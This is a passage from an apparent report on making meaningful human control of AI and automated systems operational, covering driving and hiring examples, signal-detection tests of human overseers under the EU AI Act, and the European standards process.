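In the example, the pedestrian's reason came first. In general, a team needs a way to arrange the reasons of many people, and Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed one in 2019 as part of the Delft driving project. They started from a model by the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and operational control (steering and braking). They thought this model made control too easy to achieve, because a person who only chose the destination could count as being in control, and so could the software.

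They combined it with work in the philosophy of action, which explains an action by reasons at different distances from it. A driver steers right because she intends to leave the motorway, but also because she is going home, wants to be in bed early, and hopes to do well at work the next day. Social norms and laws are more distant still, and they shape what she plans.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place all such reasons on what they call a proximity scale. Intentions to brake or turn are at the near end, followed by plans, and a society's norms and values are at the far end. A reason's position depends on how close in time it is to the behaviour and how simple it is. Only the order matters, so although someone steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth might wait 14 minutes for it to respond, the intention to avoid a crater would still be nearer than the plan for the mission. Different people typically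 hold reasons at different points on the scale, with drivers towards the near end and governments towards the far end. A white paper from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, uses a version of the scale that adds designers and policymakers. It treats the operational design domain as a distant influence, and a low maximum speed or a larger gap to other vehicles as a nearer one.

The scale helps to explain an earlier fatal Tesla crash, in 2016, when a car on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to its driver's nearest intentions, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. He also intended to arrive alive, but the car could not respond to that more distant reason because it did not detect the lorry. It also did not detect that he was in no state to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop at the roadside. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more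 automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control, provided that it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons.

They also sketch a rule for a future car, which should respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one story, Lucy insists on steering by hand through thick fog, and the car swerves around a wreck she has not seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. In the other, John sees the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car takes control from him, pulls over and calls the emergency services, because the legal duty to help outranks his plan to go home.

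The rule is only an illustration, and it would sometimes give the wrong result. For example, it would still require John to stop if he were driving a badly bleeding passenger to hospital. A reason's distance on the scale does not determine its importance, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that another society might give near reasons priority to protect drivers' freedom. Their scale therefore helps a team list and arrange reasons, but the team still has to decide which ones take priority.

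Another objection is that no car understands reasons well enough to rank them. They reply that "the system" includes people, roads and rules, so designers can build in a response beforehand. This is convincing for simple cases such as the dusk example, where the car does not need to understand "do not harm people" if its designers have capped its speed.

### Four properties, applied to hiring

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked what properties a system would need in order to satisfy tracking and tracing. Because people from different fields might answer differently, engineers, computer scientists, designers, a philosopher and an ethnographer brainstormed together, grouped their ideas by theme and arrived at four properties. They illustrated these with automated vehicles and an imagined hiring system.

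In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to set questions. Software scores the applicants for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness, based on their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and on the staff's performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software draws up the list for the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody receives an explanation of them. The employer likes the low cost and expects less discrimination.

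The first property is that the system has an explicit moral operational design domain and the AI stays within it. An ordinary operational design domain covers where a system can work, and a moral one also covers where it ought to work. To define it, the team must find out what the people involved care about. The employer wants more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants want some say in how they present themselves. These aims may conflict, since a video interview that makes applying easier also exposes people's faces and accents to the software. The domain might exclude using the system for certain jobs, or for applicants whose disability affects their speech. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral limits the hardest to enforce in software, and want people to remain able to decide that a use is unacceptable altogether.

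The second is that people and AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the system and its context. In driving, for example, the driver must not think the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge. In hiring, the difficult notion is competence. An applicant may think that teamwork means helping colleagues, while the employer may mean meeting shared deadlines. Instead of either meaning, the software has learned which expressions and words go with good reviews among existing employees. If managers have tended to favour a certain type of person, the software will too, and nobody will notice as long as everyone uses the word "competence".

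The third property is that people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. It follows an earlier analysis of cooperation between people and machines by Flemisch and colleagues, which amounts to an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they can't perform, or responsibility for a task over which they have no authority. Formally, the employer has full authority, since it sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire. But a manager who only signs the software's list has not assessed anyone. Suppose that 600 people apply and each records five minutes of video. Watching them all takes 50 hours, and the employer bought the software to save those hours. To meet the requirement, the employer can give the manager time and information, such as a sample of rejected videos before the list becomes final. Or it can stop treating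 the manager as responsible for individual rejections and hold someone else accountable for them. Both options have drawbacks, which may be why many employers settle for a signature.

The fourth is an explicit link between what the AI does and what people who are aware of their moral responsibility have done. Whoever chooses the training data or the pass mark should know at the time that they are answerable for the effects, and it should be easy to trace any outcome back to the human decisions behind it. For a rejected applicant, this might mean a log that shows who approved the training interviews, who set the pass mark and when, together with an explanation that connects her answers to the employer's definition of competence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want a condition that somebody can inspect.

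They regard all four properties as necessary but do not claim that together they are sufficient. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, and more of any one means more control. How much is enough depends on the context, and they offer no threshold. They also did not test the properties on a working product. For a designer, the properties are most useful for finding gaps. The imagined hiring system falls short on all four, and each shortfall shows which department would have to change something.

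### Calvert's principles and framework

Calvert tries to bring such proposals together for any autonomous system. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, and then five neighbouring concepts, which he chose with the help of six experts. One of these was the idea of certifying both weapons and the people in charge of them, and another was AI that people can contest. From this material he derived nine principles:

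- Near and distant influence: Distinguish the people and machines that operate the technology from those who shape it from further away, such as designers and regulators.
- Tracing: Meet the tracing condition, with a person who is also able to act.
- Tracking: Meet the tracking condition, and let people challenge how well the system does so.
- The whole system: Include the institutions and people around the technology, and the interactions between its parts.
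- Design and evaluation: Apply the concept both to systems under development and to those already in use.
- Updating: Improve control through deliberate changes, such as new software or training, and through what users and machines learn from experience.
- Co-creation: Involve a wide range of stakeholders in both design and evaluation.
- Joint control: State clearly which tasks belong to the person, which to the machine, and which they share.
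- Redundancy: Provide a fallback for when something fails.

Redundancy was not part of the earlier theory. Calvert added it because it can increase control in systems where a failure could be catastrophic.

His general framework, which extends an earlier one for vehicles and roads, is a diagram of who can influence the technology. The technology and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are manufacturers, the people who train users, and the physical surroundings. Government, regulators and society are furthest out. To draw the diagram for a particular system, a team first identifies the system's parts. It examines the people and machines close to the operation, then those further away. Next, it traces the chain of control from people to the technology, then looks at how the system can respond to human reasons.

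Applied to the car at dusk, the framework would involve people whom the stopping-distance calculation left out. A road authority could light the road, and a driving school could teach people what the car does when the light fades. The principle of updating also applies. If new software lets the sensors detect pedestrians at 50 metres, the safe speed rises from 69 to about 78 km/h. Someone then has to decide whether to raise the limit, and that may no longer be the person who approved the original one. A company that considered the translation finished at launch could easily miss this decision.

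Calvert's own example, AI that helps doctors make a diagnosis, is less definite. He suggests that a physician should approve each diagnosis before treatment and that the software should alert clinicians when its confidence is low, but he doesn't say how low. He writes that the rules must define whether physicians, hospitals or suppliers hold ultimate responsibility, but leaves the choice open. He also acknowledges that tracking is "more difficult to capture" in the framework than tracing, because the reasons have to come from the particular system. A team that follows his steps will know whom to invite and what to discuss, but will still have to write every requirement itself.

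### Where the translation fails

Conflicting reasons are hard to put into software. For *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a Delft dissertation, Suryana (2026) interviewed experts on automated vehicles about everyday situations that raise ethical questions, and studied overtaking a cyclist in more detail. The experts gave several kinds of reasons at once, and their reasons depended on the context. Suryana then turned such reasons into a form a computer can process and used them to score the paths a car might take. The scoring runs alongside a car's existing planning software, so manufacturers would not have to design a new controller.

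This is closer to practical engineering than the three earlier proposals, but any method that adds up scores has to weigh one person against another. In a constructed example, staying behind the cyclist scores 0.9 for the cyclist and 0.3 for the driver, while overtaking scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the averages are 0.6 for staying behind and 0.7 for overtaking, so the car overtakes. If the scores stay the same but the cyclist counts twice as much as the driver, the averages are 0.7 and 0.63, so the car stays behind. An engineer who sets the weights to make the car drive smoothly is also making a moral choice, perhaps without realizing it.

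There is also no test for which reasons are relevant, partly because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and it may rest on a mistake. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A driver who believes the road is empty has a motivating reason to keep going, but the pedestrian she has not seen is a normative reason to stop. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility depends on normative reasons. Their agoraphobe lacks control because he can't act on a good reason to go outside, even though his fear motivates him strongly. Yet researchers who apply the theory to cars and homes often write about intentions and plans, which are states of mind. Engineers prefer these because a car can register a destination or a foot on the brake, but not what someone ought to do.

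According to many consequentialist theories, everyone has the same moral reasons. If so, the pedestrian gives the driver, the manufacturer and a passer-by the same reason to want the car to stop. A car that tracks this reason tracks everybody's, so asking whose reasons it tracks cannot help to show which of them is responsible. Someone who holds such a theory would have to rely on tracing instead.

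Consulting the people affected is a sensible response to disagreement about relevance, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. Van de Poel told his audience that different stakeholders can produce very different hierarchies. He suggested using the hierarchy to find out whether they disagree about what a value means, about a norm or requirement, or about how to trade one value against another. This helps because two groups may discover that they agree about safety and disagree only about whether 40 metres is realistic. When they disagree about the value itself, someone with the authority to decide has to make the decision and be named as responsible for it.

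Tracing has a different weakness, because it depends on understanding, which is a state of mind. A requirement can specify eight hours of training, a passed exam or a signature under the instructions. These are evidence of understanding, but a person could provide all of them without grasping how the system fails. In a driving simulator, Suryana found that behavioural data could capture aspects of tracking but were not enough on their own to infer tracing. A driver who watches the road and keeps her hands on the wheel may still believe that the manufacturer is responsible. Researchers can ask her, and there are other ways to measure a human overseer, but a machine cannot check a specification that says "the driver understands".

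Finally, a design can meet every requirement and still fail to serve its purpose. The hen's 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. A farmer who provides it meets the requirement, though few people would call the result living space. One participant at van de Poel's lecture remarked that what is easy to measure is not necessarily what is valuable. The same problem could arise with the car at dusk. Its engineers might tune the sensors to the test track's dummy, or show that the car stops within 40 metres for a pedestrian standing in plain view, even though many pedestrians step out from behind parked vans. A speed limit derived from the sensors' range does not cover that case.

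A partial remedy is to keep the upward links in the hierarchy. Next to "at most 69 km/h at dusk", the team records that the limit lets the car stop for a pedestrian, and lists the evidence that would make the team reconsider it, such as a near miss at a lower speed. The person responsible for the requirement is then also responsible for its purpose. This depends on someone reading the record after the car goes on sale, and a company under pressure to launch the next model may not pay anyone to do it.

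### Is the concept too vague to engineer?

Critics have doubted for years that meaningful human control can lead to usable requirements. In 2015 the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre criticised people for using the term without agreeing on its meaning or having a clear way to apply it. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces choose targets, warned in 2019 that abstract concepts "are of little use if they ignore the operational context".

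Calvert replies that the concept's breadth is a strength, because each field can specify it to suit its own technology and risks. This argument has some merit, since "safety" is just as vague and engineers still design safe lifts and safe aircraft, each to different requirements. A definition of meaningful human control precise enough for a car's brakes would be useless for a hiring system, where split-second reactions don't matter and harm may not be discovered for years, if ever.

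But lift engineers also share methods for analysing failures, records of past accidents and a rough agreement on how much risk is acceptable, so a company that invented a convenient meaning of "safe lift" would soon meet resistance. Specialists in meaningful human control have little of this yet. A manufacturer could decide that the relevant reasons are its customers' intentions to steer and brake, show that the car responds to them, and declare it under meaningful human control. Breadth is a strength only if a field's specification can rule out some design that a company would otherwise have sold. The dusk calculation rules out driving at 80 km/h, but Calvert's healthcare sketch doesn't yet rule out much, because almost any diagnostic software with a doctor nearby could satisfy it.

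Another difficulty is that meaningful human control comes in degrees. One proposition Suryana defended with the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the sentence "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would probably agree, since they treat their properties as matters of degree. An approval authority, however, has to say yes or no. It can do that when the requirement is specific, such as a speed limit at dusk or a rule that recruiters must see the scores before the list is final. Whoever proposes such requirements will have to persuade the authority that a system that meets them leaves people more in control.

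## Testing whether human control is effective

An approval authority can check a speed limit at dusk with a test track and a dummy. It is harder to check that a person notices and corrects a system's mistakes, because that depends on how the person behaves after months in a dull job. Most research on such tests concerns human oversight, the narrower legal idea. It is still relevant to meaningful human control, since a design that relies on an overseer fails if the overseer cannot do what the designers expect.

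### A checklist or an experiment

In their 2025 paper on Article 14 of the AI Act, Langer and colleagues contrast two ways to test for compliance. The first is a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer's training covers what the system can and cannot do, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could probably check all of these in a day by reading the training records and looking at the screen. The second is an experiment in which real overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden.

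Auditing with the checklist costs little, but the auditor may certify oversight that does not work. The sample items follow the wording of Article 14, so a firm can pass by taking the steps the law lists, even if its overseers never catch a mistake. Adding items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift doesn't solve this, because there would always be more to add. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a firm can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

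An experiment provides direct evidence, but designing it and interpreting the results requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Its results also generalize poorly to other settings, because different systems demand different things of the people overseeing them. Overseeing an automated vehicle requires staying alert for hours, while overseeing hiring software may require training in ethical judgment. The expense could deter a small firm without a compliance department from using the AI system at all.

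Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist does not give a clear enough answer. One of the three, Veronika Lazar, works at the German Federal Office for Information Security. The paper is a workshop contribution and doesn't commit the agency to anything, but her involvement means that someone in a public authority has thought about what an ordinary audit would miss.

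The combination saves money when a firm fails outright, since there is no point in testing an overseer who has no means of stopping the system. Its weakness is the trigger for the experiment, because a checklist result can be clear but wrong, for example when the training records are complete but the overseer has stopped reading the cases. It would be safer to base the decision to run an experiment on the possible harm. A hospital whose software screens scans would then have to run one even after a perfect checklist. Experiments may become more common anyway, as a draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias.

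A written description of the oversight falls between the two in cost. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template in which a firm records who monitors which signals and how often, when they should intervene, and what authority they have to do so. The paper applies the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. An auditor who only asked whether the firm had appointed overseers would have missed this risk. But a firm can describe its oversight well and still not know how many errors its overseers catch.

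### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring oversight in experiments with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study decisions based on unclear evidence. In oversight, the signal is an error by the AI. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection.

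Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The figures are invented.

| | She flags it | She accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 hits | 20 misses | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 95 false alarms | 855 correct rejections | 950 |

She catches 30 of the 50 errors, a hit rate of 60 per cent, and misses the other 20. Her false alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10 per cent. Of her 125 flags, 30 are right (24 per cent), so about three in four create work for no benefit.

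A firm might prefer to report the overseer's overall accuracy, but when errors are rare, an overseer can score well on this measure without checking anything. She judged 885 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, or 88.5 per cent, and would have scored 95 per cent by accepting all of them.

Signal detection theory separates two things that both affect the hit rate. Each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before she flags it. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

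d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share p of the values lie. Here z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so her sensitivity is about 1.5. Someone who could not tell wrong outputs from correct ones would score 0.

She could catch 45 of the 50 errors by lowering her threshold while her sensitivity stayed the same. The formula gives a false alarm rate of 40 per cent at that lower threshold, so she would also flag 380 correct outputs. She would catch 15 more errors than at her original threshold, but raise 285 more false alarms. If the firm instead raised her sensitivity to 2.5, perhaps by showing her better information, she could catch about 44 errors with no more false alarms than at her original threshold.

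The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that a false alarm in pill dispensing may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error. The overseer in the example flags an output if it looks suspicious enough. The level of suspicion at her threshold is 2.2 times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one. Since correct outputs are 19 times as common, an output right at her threshold is still about 8.6 times as likely to be correct as wrong. Her threshold is therefore best only if a miss is about 8.6 times as bad as a false alarm. In a pharmacy a miss is probably much worse than that, so she should flag more outputs.

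If an overseer catches fewer errors in the third hour of a shift, she may have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to flag them. A break might help with the first problem and clearer instructions with the second, but the hit rate alone doesn't show which problem she has. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the tasks psychologists commonly use to study vigilance often produce too few false alarms to distinguish the two. A test of oversight therefore needs plenty of correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

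### How large a test has to be

A hit rate based on ten errors is almost worthless, because the overseer could catch four or eight of them by luck. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, fixing a hit rate of about 60 per cent to within 10 points takes

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92.2

or 93 wrong outputs. If 5 per cent of ordinary outputs are wrong, the overseer has to review some 1,860 cases to meet that many. At three minutes a case this takes 93 hours, and the firm learns only that she catches somewhere between half and 70 per cent of errors. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes 369 wrong outputs and nearly 7,400 cases.

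Spreading the work over several people takes less time but requires more judgments in total, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Suppose a tenth of the variation in whether an error gets caught comes from differences between overseers. Twenty overseers would then have to judge eight wrong outputs each, 160 in all, to give the same precision as 93 independent judgments. Comparing two designs requires even more. For the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new screen raises the hit rate from 60 to 70 per cent, researchers need about 350 wrong outputs for each screen.

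Testers can save time by planting errors. If half the outputs are wrong, 93 errors fit into 186 cases, which an overseer can review in little more than a day. But people who find many errors come to expect them and flag more readily, so the hit rate will probably be higher than in ordinary work. Sensitivity should carry over better because it doesn't depend on how readily people flag, although they may also pay closer attention when there is more to find. A test with one error in five cases would be slightly closer to normal conditions, but it would need 465 cases to include 93 errors.

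The firm also has to choose whom to test. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the subject, such as doctors, or people trained specifically to detect AI failures. A result for one group should not count as evidence about the other, and a supplier should not test its own engineers and apply the result to a customer's night-shift staff.

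### What experiments on overseers have found

Doctors often fail to notice that an AI system has broken down, even when they could do better without it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to each judge 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. Eighteen were final-year medical students and the rest were practising doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but it was right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

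The participants' own accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. The AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases and there were only two possible answers, so the 42 per cent of judgments that were wrong in those cases all repeated the AI's mistake. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly whether anything had changed, 18 had noticed.

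Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a popular remedy for automation bias known as cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it did not improve performance overall. In the last ten cases, this group was right only 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers stayed about as good throughout, yet they grew less confident in them, and did so earlier than they lost trust in the AI. The researchers suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, a supplier that informs overseers about accuracy to satisfy a checklist could make them worse at their job.

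These results should not be generalised too far. The participants sat in a quiet room with no patient and no other clinical information. In the last ten cases, the researchers also deliberately mismatched sound and picture, so it is unclear how much of the final drop came from the AI's advice. Those cases contained no correct recommendations, so they give a hit rate but no false alarm rate, and sensitivity cannot be calculated from them.

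Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for successful oversight: people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without it. In the first ten cases of their experiment, doctors with the AI did worse than the AI alone, so the oversight failed the first criterion. In the other thirty, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided doctors, so it failed the second. A supplier allowed to choose the criterion after seeing the data could report success on either part of the experiment. An authority should set the criterion beforehand and, where a malfunction could injure someone, probably insist on the second.

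Experts may also leave an error in place after finding it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with each of its five answers marked right or wrong. The exercise also carried a grade of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI system. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The teachers then gave their own grade.

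When the grade was too harsh and came from a colleague, the teachers' own grades were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair one. A regression estimated that this gap was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent, larger with the AI label, although the raw averages differed by only 0.2 points. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who thought the AI was more capable were more inclined to let its harsh grades stand, and deference was strongest among younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers.

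The effect is small, and a survey about an imaginary pupil is weak evidence of how professionals behave at work. But the asymmetry matters for test design, because an assessor who planted only generous errors would have concluded that the AI label was harmless. Assessors should plant both generous and harsh errors. The harsh ones deserve particular attention in hiring and credit scoring, because people whom the software wrongly rejects may never find out about the mistake.

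There is some evidence that simple measures can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. A warning costs almost nothing, so a firm has little reason not to try one. But the firm should measure the effect on its own staff, because cognitive forcing also seemed sensible before Schlicker and colleagues tested it.

### Four conditions an overseer has to meet

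If overseers miss too many errors, the firm needs to know why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks.

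Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder these conditions, such as time pressure and job design, and suggest that assessors could start with them. They don't specify tests, but the checks below are one possible set.

| Condition | Possible check | How the check could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Have her override an output during ordinary work, and follow the case to see whether the outcome changes and how long it takes | The override works, but she has no time to use it on a busy day |
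| Access to relevant knowledge | Measure her sensitivity with planted errors, then ask what kinds of error the system makes | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Self-control | Compare her results at the start and end of a full shift | A one-hour test ends before her attention fades |
| Fitting intentions | Examine what the firm rewards, and whether she overrides less often when an override means extra paperwork | She behaves better while someone is looking |

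Following the case to its outcome guards against what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. It may also help to ask overseers how much influence they have. In a drone oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. But a feeling of influence is poor evidence by itself, because a convincing dummy button might produce it too.

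To find out why an overseer lacks knowledge, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information was available, whether she noticed it, and whether she interpreted it correctly. Suppose the overseer who missed 20 errors was not shown the original documents in 12 of those cases, overlooked a warning in five, and misread a warning in three. More training would help with at most eight of the errors, while the other 12 require a change to the screen. Article 14 refers to interpreting the system's output but not its input, a gap that Sterz and colleagues also point out.

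Overseers' intentions are the hardest to check, and the Act barely addresses them. A human resources manager who oversees hiring software for fairness may also have to fill posts with the highest-scoring candidates, so every correction she makes conflicts with her other task. Accountability can also discourage overrides if an overseer has to justify each one in a report but never has to justify accepting an output. An auditor can find both problems in job descriptions and reporting rules without questioning anyone's character.

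Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible, so testing them gives evidence about whether a firm can fairly hold its overseer responsible. They take self-control from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which tracking and tracing are also based. But passing the test doesn't quite establish tracing, which also requires someone to know that others may hold them to account.

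The four conditions, like the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, do not specify how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues chose words such as "sufficient" so that the definition would fit both a factory robot and a university's admissions software. Somebody still has to decide, for instance, that a hit rate of 60 per cent is too low for reading scans.

### Results that mislead or expire

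Every calculation so far assumes that someone knows which outputs are wrong. Heart sound classifications can be checked against a diagnosis, but people may not agree on which outputs are unfair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the requirements, and the software passes exactly those 80. The overseer flags the result because 50% of the men passed but only 30% of the women. The flag is a hit if fairness means equal pass rates, but a false alarm if it means equal chances for equally qualified people. Langer, Baum and Schlicker conclude that anyone measuring how well unfairness is detected must first choose a standard of fairness.

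Sometimes people agree on the standard but find an output only somewhat unfair. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) adapts the method to such cases by letting a judgment count partly as a hit and partly as a miss. Outputs then don't have to be classed as either fair or unfair, but someone still has to decide how unfair each one is. A panel of people with different interests could rate the test cases in advance, and the test report should then include how often they disagreed.

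People usually try harder when they know they are being tested. An announced test therefore tends to show an overseer's best performance, which is useful if even that is too low. Laboratory tests can also understate performance, since a doctor may take less care over a recording than over a patient. Planting errors in ordinary work avoids both problems. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a hospital or a recruitment office, someone must withdraw each planted error before it affects anyone, and staff should have agreed in general to unannounced checks.

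Changes to the software can make a test result obsolete. Suppose an update reduces the errors in the constructed example from 50 to 10 per 1,000, and the overseer keeps the same hit rate and false alarm rate. She now catches six errors and raises 99 false alarms, so only about 6 per cent of her flags are right. She will probably begin to flag fewer cases. Repeating the test on ordinary cases would take 9,300 of them instead of 1,860, because a more accurate system produces fewer errors for her to find.

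An update may also replace familiar errors with new ones that the overseer hasn't learned to recognise, and new staff may perform differently from those who took the test. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, a later version of Langer, Lazar and Baum's paper, lists when to update compliance testing among the unsolved difficulties. A workable rule might be to repeat a small test after every significant update, and the full one only if the small test or the override records show a change. Assessors could also borrow a much cheaper method from industrial control rooms, where they go through set scenarios with the operators.

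Some malfunctions are easier to detect from many cases than from one. A hospital that checked an AI's readings of 200 heart recordings against the later confirmed diagnoses would expect about 20 errors if the AI was 90 per cent accurate, and about 80 if its accuracy had fallen to 60 per cent. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share the monitoring with doctors. The people who monitor the pooled results also need testing, for example by giving them records of a gradual decline in accuracy and measuring how long they take to report it.

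AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, may act too fast for anyone to review. If agents take one action a second and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, she can check one in thirty. Even if she catches 60 per cent of the errors in the actions she checks, she catches only 2 per cent of all errors, often after the action has taken effect. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents, and suggest guardrails that developers put in place before deployment. An assessor could then test whether the agents can get past those guardrails and whether the person in charge can stop them all before they do serious damage, since a high hit rate on single actions would be very weak evidence of either.

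## Getting the research into technical standards

Few firms will pay for experiments on their human overseers unless an auditor asks for the results, and auditors take most of their questions from standards. In the EU, the most relevant text is prEN 18229-3, a draft standard on human oversight that national standards bodies published for comment in the summer of 2026. If the European Commission eventually cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the parts of Article 14 of the AI Act that it covers. Until then, researchers who know the procedure can help change the wording.

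### How a European standard is made

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, BSI in the United Kingdom and NEN in the Netherlands. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission asked them for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and replaced that request with a new one in 2025. It described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into a complaint about it.

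| Stage | What happens | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission lists the legal requirements that need a standard | Point out a gap to the Commission, or to a consumer or trade union body that it consults |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group write the text | Join through a national body or a liaison organisation |
| Assessment | The Commission checks the draft against the law and a list of criteria | Help the group to word requirements that will pass |
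| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | Send comments, even without belonging to a national body |
| Resolving comments | The editor proposes an answer to each comment, and the group discusses requests to reconsider | Defend a comment in the meeting, if a member of the group |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | Brief the national committee beforehand |
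| Citation | The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal | Ask a government or the European Parliament to object if the standard falls short of the law |

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote. The Commission also decided to assess each requested AI standard before its public enquiry, so that it would not have to reject a finished text.

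Its criteria rule out much of what a specialist in meaningful human control might propose. A requirement must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. It should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a firm. "The overseer understands how the system fails" would probably not pass. A researcher could instead propose that people with the intended training, using the screen the provider supplies, must catch a stated share of planted errors and stay below a stated rate of false alarms. That is closer to a property of the product, and another laboratory could repeat the test. But someone would have to set the required share and rate, and research has not yet supplied those figures.

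### What the first AI standard took

EN 18286 was the first standard to get through this procedure for the AI Act. It covers quality management, meaning the internal processes a provider needs to comply with the Act. The working group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the committee's work on behalf of workers.

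The public enquiry then produced 1,288 comments, and the draft failed both tests for approval, the number of national members in favour and their share of the population, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports. The editor prepared responses to the comments, and the group set aside five days in London in March 2026 for requests to reconsider those responses. Discussing all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes for each.

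The second attempt succeeded. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and by the end of July CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced the standard's publication. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, reports that the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group's unanimous agreement.

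The failed enquiry shows the risk of concentrating on the working group. Its members take part as individual experts, but countries cast the votes, and the people who decide a country's vote may never have heard the arguments that convinced the group. A researcher with a proposal on human oversight therefore needs allies in several national committees, preferably including those of some large countries.

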